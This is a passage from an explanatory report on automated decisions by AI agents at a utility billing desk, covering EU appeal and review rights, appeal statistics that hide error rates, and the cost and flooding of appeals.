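A decision can count as automated even if a person approved it. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's closure of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic and treated the closures as automated decisions. A court might reach the same conclusion about a manager who approves every score the agent produces.

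### Legal rights and their limits

Three EU laws give people rights that bear directly on such decisions, but each covers a different group.

| Law | Whom it protects | What it offers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | People subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects | In most commercial cases, a human review and the chance to give their view and contest the decision | In force since May 2018 |
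| Article 86 of the AI Act | People who suffer serious effects from a decision based on certain high-risk systems | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably not usable until December 2027 |
| The Platform Work Directive | People who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders | Explanations, human review and correction of wrong decisions | Most countries have missed the deadline of December 2, 2026 |

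Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The Amsterdam ruling shows that a company can't avoid the article by adding a person who approves everything. It can't always avoid it by dividing the work, either. In its *SCHUFA* ruling (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. This could matter for groups of agents, where one agent's assessment often settles what the next one does.

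If the billing desk were in the EU, its customer would still have to show that the decision seriously affected her. A refused refund of €140 might not be enough, but she would have a better argument if the desk passed the debt to a collector and damaged her credit record.

The article may also become weaker. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies use automated decisions for a contract even when a person could have made them. Member states settled their position on the wider GDPR changes in October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position.

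Article 86 covers uses such as hiring, staff assessment and credit scoring, so it could help the handler more than the billing customer. It gives a right to an explanation but not to a review or a different result. It depends on the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed, so the handler may have to rely on the GDPR until December 2027.

The Platform Work Directive goes furthest, requiring a platform to reply within two weeks when a worker asks it to review a decision. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer compensation. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) says the directive also bans firing by algorithm. But Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* explains that the directive covers only businesses that organize paid work by individuals at a client's request, at least partly online, and that use automated monitoring or decision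 systems. It almost certainly doesn't cover a utility with its own salaried billing staff.

The directive also needs national laws before most workers can use it against a private company. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had fully implemented it by the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report based on EUobserver research. Some other countries already had laws that covered parts of it. Most of the EU's approximately 43 million platform workers are therefore still waiting for the full set of rights.

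### Few appeals and many errors

Figures from other automated or partly automated decisions show that a manager cannot safely treat a low number of appeals as evidence that the agents are doing well.

| Decisions | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| US private Medicare insurers' refusals to approve treatment, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7%, fully or partly |
| Claims denied by insurers on HealthCare.gov, a US insurance marketplace, 2023 | Under 1% | 44% |
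| Videos removed by YouTube, April to June 2020 | Under 3% | About 50% |

The insurance figures come from KFF, a US health-policy research group. They combine decisions made by people and by software. Some appeals succeed because a doctor sends in missing documents, so a reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was careless. YouTube's own figures are closer to a test of automation. When the pandemic kept its reviewers away from the office, the company let software remove more videos without a human check. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 25% to 50%, but fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal in either period.

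The success rate of appeals doesn't measure the overall error rate, because people who appeal differ from people who don't. On appeal, the Medicare insurers reversed about 9.6% of all their refusals (11.7% × 81.7%) and upheld about 2.1%. Nobody appealed the other 88.3%. The share of all refusals that deserved reversal could therefore be anywhere from about 10%, if all the unappealed refusals would have been upheld, to about 98%, if none would have been.

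Appeals can be misleading, as two hypothetical billing desks illustrate. Each desk refuses 10,000 customers a year, and 1% of those it was right to refuse still appeal.

| | Desk A | Desk B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share of wrongly refused customers who appeal | 5% | 50% |
| Appeals in total | 50 + 90 = 140 | 50 + 99 = 149 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 36% | 34% |

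The two sets of appeal figures look almost the same, although Desk A makes ten times as many mistakes. Its customers may have received vague letters, or been too busy or discouraged to appeal.

To learn the error rate, someone has to examine decisions that nobody appealed. Michigan eventually reviewed its old fraud findings, including those nobody had contested. Of the 40,195 findings that MiDAS had made alone, 85% were wrong. Staff had been involved in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. A company can get a similar estimate much sooner by having an experienced handler check a random sample of refusals.

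### Cost, floods of appeals and delay

The billing desk has little time for human review. Suppose it refuses 600 disputes a day, 3% of those customers appeal, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. The 18 appeals would take six hours, which is all of one handler's review time and costs $300 at the rate used earlier. If a third of the appeals succeed, the desk corrects six mistakes. At $50 each, those corrections are worth about as much as the reviews cost. The larger benefit comes from finding a fault that affects other people. If one appeal reveals the problem with replaced meters, the desk can prevent the ten wrong refusals that problem causes each day.

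Customers' own AI agents could increase the number of appeals, because an agent can write one with almost no effort. If half of the 600 refused customers had agents that appealed automatically, the reviews would take 100 hours a day, but the three handlers have only 18 hours a day between them. Some customers might also appeal every bill in the hope that the company will pay them to drop the appeal.

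EU governments face a similar problem with requests for personal data. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describes their proposal to let an organization treat a request as excessive if it can show abusive intent, for example when someone sends many near-identical requests only to cause harm. A utility could adopt a similar rule for appeals, with the burden of proof on the utility. A high number of appeals shouldn't be enough to prove abuse, since a faulty agent would also lead to many appeals. Charging a fee would reduce appeals more reliably, but it would also deter poor customers with good cases.

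It seems better to make large numbers of appeals easier to handle. Software can group appeals that raise the same point, so that one handler can investigate 40 complaints about replaced meters together. Agents that write appeals may even help people who would never have complained on their own.

A customer who knows she owes the money may still appeal to postpone paying. For small debts, the delay costs the utility little. At 10% annual interest, waiting 30 days for $140 costs about $1.15, far less than the harm of sending an incorrect debt to a collector. The utility can still ask her to pay the part of the bill she doesn't dispute.

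Some actions can't wait for an appeal. If an agent finds signs that someone has tampered with a meter and left live wires exposed, the company should cut the power first. The customer should then be able to give their side the same day to a person who has the authority to restore the supply as soon as it is safe.
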